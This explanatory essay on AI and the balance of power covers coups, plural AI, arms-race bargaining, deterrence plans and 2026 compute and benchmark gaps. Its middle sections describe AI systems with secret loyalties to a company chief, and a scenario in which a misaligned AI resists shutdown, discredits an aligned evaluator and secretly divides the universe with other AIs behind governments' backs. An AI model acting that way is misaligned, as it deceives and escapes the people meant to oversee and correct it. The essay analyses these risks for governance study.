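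Under separation of powers, a state's constitution divides power among different bodies so that no one of them can do much harm alone. James Madison argued in the *Federalist Papers* in 1788 that each officeholder's ambition would restrain the others. Separation of powers needs more agreement than a balance of power does, because the officeholders have to accept the constitution.

The way a government arranges its AIs can matter more than how many it has. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given company's AI is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, and that these chances are independent. If the army can act only when three companies' AIs all approve, a coup would require all three to be disloyal, which has a 0.1% chance. If each of the three controls enough weapons to stage a coup alone, one disloyal AI is enough, and the chance of having at least one is about 27%.

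### Rulers who need few supporters

Selectorate theory explains why it matters how many people a ruler depends on. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. The winning coalition may be around half of the voters in a democracy and a handful of generals in a military junta.

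Rulers can reward their coalition with private goods, such as money and government jobs, or provide public goods, such as clean water and fair courts, which benefit everyone. Private goods are an efficient way to buy loyalty from a few people but become expensive when the ruler needs the loyalty of many.

Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend and needs W supporters. The ruler spends g on public goods and divides the rest equally among the supporters. Each supporter then gets

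(100 − g) / W + 0.2√g

while everyone else gets only 0.2√g. To stop a challenger from making a better offer, the ruler chooses the g that is best for the supporters. For coalitions of up to 100 people, this works out as g = 0.01W².

| Supporters needed | Spent on public goods | Benefit to each supporter | Benefit to each other citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| **50** | 25 | 2.5 | 1 |
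| **100** | 100 | 2 | 2 |

The ruler is equally selfish in every row. Supporters of the ruler with the smallest coalition also have the most to lose by switching sides. If a challenger needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, each person has only about a 1% chance of being among them.

Political scientists disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's statistical tests did not properly separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general. The narrower claim that rulers neglect people they don't need is easier to accept, and it matters most for AI.

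Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI replaces them, even a dictator has fewer people to keep happy. In the example, a ruler who needed only one supporter would spend 0.01 on public goods, and everyone else would get 0.02.

In his reply to Scott Alexander, Buterin described AI developers in similar terms. He thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, and that plan C is one result.

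### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines what could happen if AI surpassed top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. According to Forethought's summary, the most likely coup plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

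"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three ways in which AI makes a coup easier. The first is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. A general who plans a coup today has to persuade other officers, any of whom might refuse or warn the government. Obedient AI systems would let the general skip most of that persuasion, shrinking what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition, the group whose support is needed to hold power.

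AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A company might supply the AI systems used by several ministries and the army, and these systems would appear to follow the law until the company's chief executive told them to stop. The government would seem to depend on a large coalition but would actually depend on one person.

The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use AI to plan strategy, develop weapons and sway the public while nobody else had anything comparable. Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between projects, where one developer is far ahead, from concentration within the leading project, where a few insiders control its capabilities. Competition between companies helps with the first kind but does little about the second.

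*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could take over the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last route may be the hardest to recognise, because each step can look like an ordinary change in how a government works.

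The historical argument behind this, as 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* puts it, is that industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to remain competitive, which helped democracy flourish, and that advanced AI may reverse this. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, questions whether laws and other explicit checks would be enough once institutions no longer needed people's labour.

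Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This is more limited pluralism than Naam's, since a legislature, a court and a rival ministry can all have access to a model that is closed to the public.

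Having several suppliers could also help a would-be autocrat. If one company's AI refuses illegal orders, they may be able to buy a more obedient one from a competitor. To prevent this, the law has to require every supplier's AI to refuse such orders, or require several systems to approve before any of them uses force.

### One Western project or several

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their leading labs into one government-backed project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analysed the idea for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

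A merger would end the race between Western labs, but Hadshar and Davidson found its effect on the race with China unclear. China might speed up in response. The effect on security is also hard to predict. A single project would have more money to protect its secrets and might give spies fewer targets, but it could provoke larger and earlier attacks.

In "Should there be just one Western AGI project?", Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that merging Western projects into one would probably concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitors and close ties to the US government, and the rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI. One small group might then control both the most capable AI and the state that is supposed to regulate it. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They think it is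 more useful to improve whichever arrangement emerges, for example by designing checks for a single project in case governments create one.

An international project would spread control more widely, but it raises the same question of who governs it. In 2023, Buterin warned that a proposed multinational AGI consortium might become a minimal world government. As the news site BlockTempo reports, he pointed out that people didn't seem to trust any specific way of running one. In a poll he posted on Twitter, most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let a single group control it.

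### More defenders and more attackers

One objection to spreading powerful AI is that some people will use it to attack others. Buterin's answer is to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and better ways to detect and block infections. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He proposed it in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin was unhappy with both enthusiasts and pessimists, and the website Unchained quotes his complaint about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

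In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview published in November 2026, Naam argues that broad access is the best way to get AI tools to defenders. There is some support for this in software. Altman told Cheeky Pint that AI had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and that he expected it to find many more. But he also thought AI would help people redesign operating systems and networks to be safer. Defenders who get the AI first can fix a flaw before anybody exploits it.

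The safety benefit of having many AIs depends on how quickly defence improves. Suppose 10 groups would carry out an attack if they had powerful AI, and each attack has a 10% chance of success, so that on average one succeeds. If wider access raises the number of groups to 1,000, defenders have to cut the success rate to 0.1% to keep that average at one. They might manage that in software, where one patch can protect millions of computers. It would be much harder against an engineered virus, because each person has to be vaccinated, and an average of one successful attack might already be far too many. Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's July essay, made a similar point by comparing a diversity of AIs to a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

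Naam replies in the interview that every technology has caused damage and that strict controls on AI could themselves lead to totalitarianism. He thinks competition between several companies with closed models is much less risky than a monopoly, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk further. A company that discovers misuse of a closed model can cut off the user, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Someone who worries about both coups and biological weapons could therefore support competition between closed models, with access for many institutions, and still oppose releasing the weights of the most dangerous ones.

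Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Patel (2026), introducing the interview *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Causing extinction is different from overthrowing a government, but it might be hard to rule out with a system that powerful. So the disagreement is partly about how capable a single system can become before others can stop it, and partly about who would control the restrictions.

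### When the AIs make a deal

Parekh, who also favours a plural world, argued in 2024 that with billions of AIs, no single one would be more likely to take over the world than a single human. But AIs could work together, and human conquerors have always had allies. In one of Critch's stories, three automated organisations avoid conflict by dividing the planet among themselves. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) works through a more detailed version of this problem.

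The scenario is based on AI 2027, an earlier one by the same group, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain dominates American AI. In the new scenario, two US rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. OpenBrain's most capable AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and resists when the government orders it shut down. Compared with AI 2027, alignment is also slightly easier, the US government is more competent, and AI is more persuasive.

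At first, competition does some good. NeuroMorph rushes out a model that causes four deaths in a hospital, which draws public and government attention. The company raises the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris builds on NeuroMorph's research to produce Elara-3, which is mostly aligned, and the two companies merge.

The government then has Elara-3 and Agent-4 evaluate each other, much like Naam's proposal that people use each other's AIs as checks. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 is more capable and makes Elara-3 look suspicious too, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president still orders Agent-4's shutdown, though many people abroad come to believe the United States is acting out of self-interest.

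Agent-4 survives and forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI, Deep-2, which is also misaligned. By December 2027, the two can threaten a devastating war, although they would probably lose it. They offer Elara-3 a settlement. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth, and the three will divide the rest of the universe:

- Deep-2 gets 50% of space.
- Agent-4 gets 25%.
- Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

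Elara-3 accepts. Governments sign a public treaty to limit AI. The three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and their own deal, which most of the governments don't know about. Humanity survives and settles other galaxies, but permanently loses three quarters of space. China's leaders do even worse, because their own AI has betrayed them and a US-led world government eventually replaces them.

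The weaker side would get so much because both sides prefer a wide range of deals to war. In November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%. At those odds, an AI that cares only about its share of space and doesn't mind risk would prefer any share above 10% to a fight. Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. The misaligned AIs can use Elara-3's concern for people to push for more.

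The scenario's author concludes that a close race puts more pressure on companies to neglect safety, but also makes them release powerful models earlier, which alerts society to what AI can do. The author also concludes that a race produces a greater variety of AIs, with uncertain results. If each of three companies independently has a 30% chance of building an aligned system, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%, compared with 30% for a single company. But the chance that at least one system is misaligned rises from 70% to about 97%.

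Safety then depends on whether the aligned systems can restrain the others. According to the author, aligned systems have the advantage of telling the truth, and they also gain human support if people recognise their honesty. An honest model also tends to stay honest, because its developers can notice when its goals begin to drift and correct them. But misaligned systems can act without asking permission and exploit any field where attack is easier than defence. The author also concludes that AIs with different goals can often gain by cooperating, but only if they can make credible commitments to each other.

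This is one possible future, and small changes could alter its ending. The author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team and thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, found its sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic. He suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won.

A defender of plural AI could reply that three AIs are too few. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of reporting a secret deal to people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 27% with three AIs and more than 99% with 50. This works only if the AIs are independent and people can act on what they learn. In the scenario, Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which goes along with the deal because it sees no better way to avoid a war.

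## The case for binding rules among rivals

The three AIs in the AI Futures Project's scenario had Consensus-1 to enforce their deal, but governments have no such enforcer. Some researchers therefore think that neither aligning models well nor having many of them will keep people safe unless the rivals who build them accept common rules and have good reason to follow those rules.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war (one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later), a series of disruptions that adds up to a collapse, and the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Aligning every model would directly prevent only the takeover. Having more developers wouldn't prevent such a war or the gradual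 loss of influence either, because rivalry drives both.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself can make others less safe, because no higher authority can make it use its weapons only for defence. Suppose a state trains an AI to find flaws in its own power grid. The same AI can find flaws in a rival's grid, so the rival trains one too, and both may end up more exposed than before.

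AI could make this worse, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Planes and missiles are easy to count, but nobody can measure AI capabilities precisely, so two states can easily disagree about which is stronger. Merely talking about a race may also start one. Rendall and his co-authors see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that China may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that there is a race.

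### A deal that cannot last

Mutual fear doesn't fully explain why states fight. War harms both sides, so there should be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a state with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour. The two could divide what is at stake roughly 80 to 20 without going to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from making such a deal and found two main answers.

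One obstacle to agreement between rivals is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese knew their own army's strength better than the Russians did, but the Russians wouldn't have believed them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A state whose AI had found a way to shut down its rival's air defences would have the same difficulty.

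Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even if the two sides understand each other perfectly and their aims never change.

Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 in each of ten periods. The pie could be territory, trade or influence. Either state can start a war, which settles the matter for good. The winner gets the whole pie in every remaining period, and the damage costs each side 0.1 per period. At present each state would win with a probability of 0.5, but in the next period AI will raise one side's chance to 0.9. If the declining side fights now, it can expect

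10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4.0

If it waits, the rising side will be able to get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period by going to war, and won't accept less than that in a deal. This leaves at most 0.2 for the declining side. Even if the rising side gives up the whole pie in the first period to keep the peace, the declining side gets only

1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The declining side may therefore attack now, although a deal would leave both sides better off. An equal split in all ten periods would give each side 5, while a war now would give each 4. The rising side would promise such a split, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise. From the second period onwards, the rising side would get 4.5 by keeping its promise and 7.2 by breaking it. Perfectly aligned AI advisers would give both governments these same figures.

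Fairly small changes to the numbers would prevent this war. The declining side would rather wait if AI raised the rising side's chance to only 0.76, or if each side lost 0.17 per period by fighting. The speed of the change matters too. If the rising side's chance went up by 0.1 per period until it reached 0.9, it could keep buying off the declining side, which could get up to 5.1 by waiting.

There is therefore good reason to doubt that two nuclear powers would fight a preventive war over AI, because it would cost them far more than 0.17. Fearon himself argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity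 that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger couldn't punish the other after being killed, and a state couldn't punish a rival that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

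In Fearon's model, no peaceful deal will hold if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war costs each side 10% of the value of what is in dispute, the gain must exceed 20 percentage points. Fearon thought real first-strike advantages more often make a deal harder to find than rule one out. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Taiwan could become the subject of such a dispute because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

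### Making restraint pay

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races to AGI alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring world domination, and the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because of the added risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

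This is a little generous, because with their numbers a country still never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races. They reply that only the order of the numbers matters and, more importantly, that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. An enforceable penalty would be a firmer reason to hold back. If it lowered the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, in which each country does better by holding back whenever it expects the other to do the same.

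### Plan A: slow down in public

Scott Alexander used "plan A" for any attempt at a global pause. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses the name for a particular deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of its main steps, and Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explains the details in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It would go roughly as follows:

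1. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They declare where their AI chips are, and everyone stops training new models while they negotiate.
2. Training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish how they design and train their models, along with logs of what their research data centres are doing. Customers' conversations stay private.
3. Dozens of companies around the world use this research to catch up. Each government regulates its own companies, and everyone can see what the others allow.
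4. The two powers make it easy to destroy each other's new data centres. American chips stop working unless China keeps sending them a code, and Chinese chips need a code from the United States. Each country could also build its data centres abroad, for example the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, where its rival could seize them without attacking its home territory.
5. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at AI that matches top human experts, and uses it to work on alignment. If that work fails, the pause can continue past 2040.

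The fourth step is called mutually assured compute destruction. Its premise is that the world will build far more computing power during the slowdown, so if the deal then collapsed, a race would go much faster than it would have in 2029. Destroying the new data centres would return everyone to roughly where they started.

Plan A relies on having several powers. A regulator who deals with one company may hear only that company's side, whereas a rival has a strong incentive to point out the dangers of that company's work. Kokotajlo compares this to a trial with a lawyer on each side. Similarly, if a Chinese regulator approved an experiment that frightened the Americans, they could see it and respond, first through diplomacy and, as a last resort, by destroying the computers. In terms of the pie, Plan A spreads the change in power over many periods and tries to keep either side from reaching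 0.9 first.

Secret projects are the obvious worry. By one estimate, about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so a hidden project would have very little. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks such a project could reach superintelligence in two years should also expect the main projects, if unrestrained, to get there within months. A fast takeoff would make the deal harder to enforce, but it would also make having no deal more dangerous.

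The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He would now start instead with American rules that don't wait for a treaty. For example, companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks this would slow China down too, because so much Chinese progress builds on American work.

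### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which relies more on threats. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a more general version, and suggests that it may come about by default:

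1. Governments watch each other's most advanced AI projects.
2. If a project seems likely to give its owner a decisive advantage, or to produce an AI that nobody can control, rival governments sabotage it, for example by hacking it or poisoning the model.
3. If that doesn't work, they climb an escalation ladder, which ends with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.
4. Every government expects this, so none of them starts such a project.

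This approach also uses rivalry as a safety measure. It needs at least two powers that can sabotage each other's projects. They don't have to like or trust each other, but it helps if they agree on some rules. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see inside them. Rivals also kept themselves vulnerable on purpose during the Cold War. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences because a country that could shoot down the other's missiles would no longer fear retaliation.

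In the example with the pie, sabotage would keep the rising side's chance below 0.9, so its rival would have no need to start a war. MAIM differs from Plan A mainly in consent. Under Plan A, each country builds data centres that its rival can switch off, while under MAIM, each has to break into data centres that the other is trying to defend.

### Which project crosses the line?

A threat works best when everyone knows what will trigger it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, finds no obvious point at which a country should attack. It also expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) makes a similar criticism.

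Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose rivals start 20 large projects in a year and one of them is a bid for superintelligence. If spies recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless project 10% of the time, they would raise, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. If every alarm led to an attack, about two thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

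Both sides also have to believe in the danger. The first premise listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If Chinese leaders don't expect that, they have little reason to attack, and American leaders have little reason to fear an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM works only if the most important players already believe in it.

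The usual reply is to call for more openness, and Plan A calls for the most. Published logs would make it much easier to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary training run. But people would still have to judge how dangerous the research is, and Kokotajlo, whose plan this is, worries most that regulators will approve something they shouldn't. He thinks any plan to build superintelligence carries this risk, and that people who can't accept it should favour shutting the research down.

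### Escalation

Bombing a data centre might start a nuclear war, though hacking one is unlikely to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the leading projects will probably get much better at keeping out hackers and spies, perhaps with AI's help. A government that wanted to stop one of them might then have no option but missiles. The RAND critics go further, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of such strikes isn't credible.

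Plan A addresses this with kill switches and data centres in third countries. Kokotajlo wants the destruction of data centres to be expensive but kill almost no one, so that it helps countries avoid a world war rather than starting one. This is a real improvement on firing missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, although both countries would have to agree to it years before they needed it.

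Defenders of deterrence can also argue that an unrestrained race may be no safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think both would raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which would raise it more. They see deterrence mainly as a way to buy time. It won't last forever, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers work without the huge data centres that are easy to target.

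Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what it will be able to do and governments are more likely to miscalculate. If she is right, a delay until 2040 could prolong the most dangerous years. Plan A would reduce this uncertainty by publishing the research, but sabotage alone would not.

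### Would anyone press the button?

Tom Davidson supports much of Plan A but doubts its last line of defence. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to flammable structures built in a city while a fire burns outside its gates. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed a few days to notice a violation could be too late.

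Davidson's greatest concern is that if one side broke the deal, the other might not retaliate. In the Cold War, each side refrained from a nuclear attack because the other would respond in kind. Here the same fear protects the side that cheats, because if the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. To stop the Americans from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

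Suppose China would lose 40% of everything it values by pressing the button, and all of it if an American superintelligence went wrong. China should press the button only if it thinks the chance of the superintelligence going wrong is above 40%. The United States could therefore pursue a project that everyone thought had a 30% chance of ending in disaster, and China would still have no reason to press the button. The more the economy came to depend on AI, the larger the risk China would have to tolerate.

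Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He wants acting to require a large sacrifice, because otherwise governments might destroy each other's computers over a tariff. He argues that if other countries weren't frightened enough to act, the risk would probably be lower than it is now, and the world would at least have had several years to prepare.

Davidson offers two remedies. One is to let AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it risks the kind of machine error that starts Critch's flash war. The other is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software, which would leave far fewer chips for a violator to use. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but objects that algorithmic progress can't be undone the way a data centre can be switched off. Davidson replies that it is easier to start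 with few chips and add more later than to get rid of them once people depend on them.

### Who controls the enforcers?

Rules strong enough to stop a superpower could also help someone dominate everyone else. An international agency that controlled most of the world's advanced chips would be close to Bostrom's singleton, much like the AGI consortium that Buterin warned about.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes dividing the power to enforce rules, to guard against a tyrannical agency. An international organisation would run most frontier computing in a few secure facilities and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Its member states could stop the organisation, usually through collective off-switches and in extreme cases by acting alone. This safeguard depends on several states keeping the means to act and not conspiring with each other.

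Plan A avoids a global regulator, but it gives the two powers that hold the switches great influence over everyone else. Adding a third power isn't simple. Davidson asks where Europe would put its data centres. If some were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither could stop Europe alone, and the United States couldn't prevent Europe and China from cheating together. MAIM also favours countries with powerful hackers and missiles, since a country that can't sabotage anyone has little say in where the red lines are.

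Enforcement can also concentrate power inside a country. A president who can license or halt every AI project could use that authority against political rivals. Kokotajlo proposes a separation of powers, in which the Supreme Court or a congressional committee would oversee such decisions.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer. Rendall and colleagues note that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods could prevent accidents even if every treaty failed, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because it wouldn't stop the balance of power from shifting.

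## Will one developer pull far ahead of the rest?

Most of the arguments so far depend on how big a lead one developer can build. If one developer gets far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the goals of the winning system matter more than any treaty. If the leaders stay within weeks of each other, plan C has no long lead to use for safety work, and the rivals will have to balance, bargain or fight. By late 2026 there was enough data to say that the race at the top was close. It is much harder to predict whether it will stay close, because AI may be speeding up the research that produces better AI.

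### The gap between the leaders

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, so that people can compare models released at different times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 at its release on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

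To turn a lead in points into a lead in time, divide it by the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives

lead = 5 points / 14 points per year ≈ 0.36 years

or a little over four months. But eight days after the release, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. Four months is how long the best score would normally take to rise by 5 points. A rival that has nearly finished its own next model can catch up much sooner.

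The news site ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic had taken first place on the index for the first time in over a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* for October that the two companies were tied.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's best score | OpenAI's best score |
|---|---|---|
| **June** | 161 | 160 |
| **23 October** | 169 | 169 |
| **9 November** | 174 | 169 |
| **17 November** | 174 | Roughly level |

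Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, which put it about two and a half months behind the leaders at the usual rate of progress.

A 5-point gap is probably too large to be noise. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored only 3 points lower in October. Scores do change after a release, though. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra still had 166 points, 3 fewer than in October.

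A single score also hides which model is ahead in each skill. Lee found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but 3 points behind it in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the next generation using a separate set of 206 professional tasks, with GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but weak at software engineering. The skill that matters most for a self-reinforcing lead is AI research, and the model with the highest average may not be the best at it.

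The biggest limitation of the public scores is that they cover only models the public can use. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. If a lab improves by 28 points a year and withholds its best model for three months, its public score will be 7 points too low, which is more than the gap that made news in November.

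### China's lag in models and in chips

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open models lag by six to seven months, based on when closed models reached a similar score. Cybersecurity scores have been rising faster than the general rate of 14 points a year, at which an 11-point gap would mean a lag of more than nine months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

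A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. In Epoch's experiments, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't reached users yet.

China is only about half a year behind in at least one important skill, but it is much further behind in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a roughly sevenfold difference. New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate sevenfold growth takes a little over two years, so China is roughly two years behind in chips.

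The gap looks even larger at individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Nobody outside knows how many chips it holds, so they worked it out in steps:

1. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove.
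2. From this they estimated that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.
3. They used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled that space.
4. They left out one building that showed no sign of operating yet, and converted the rest into the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The researchers estimated Horinger's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Even at the top of that range the gap is very large, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

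China is held back by a shortage of chips, not electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States and more than 24 in China, a much smaller gap than the one in chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think US export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

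Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* story, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, though foreign governments could cut off this access.

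The effect of a chip shortage depends on how many chips it takes to build a leading model. Suppose training one takes 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so if Horinger's chips ran at 40% of that speed, the site could train the model in about five weeks.

That calculation makes China's position look better than it is. Horinger is also needed for other work, and a lab needs far more computing power to find a good training method than to run it once. But chips alone don't decide who leads. SpaceX owns the largest data centre, yet OpenAI and Anthropic made the three highest-scoring models in October. Z.ai has also done well with Chinese hardware. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reports that its earlier GLM-5.2 led the open-weight rankings in June using Huawei's chips.

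### Is AI speeding up AI research?

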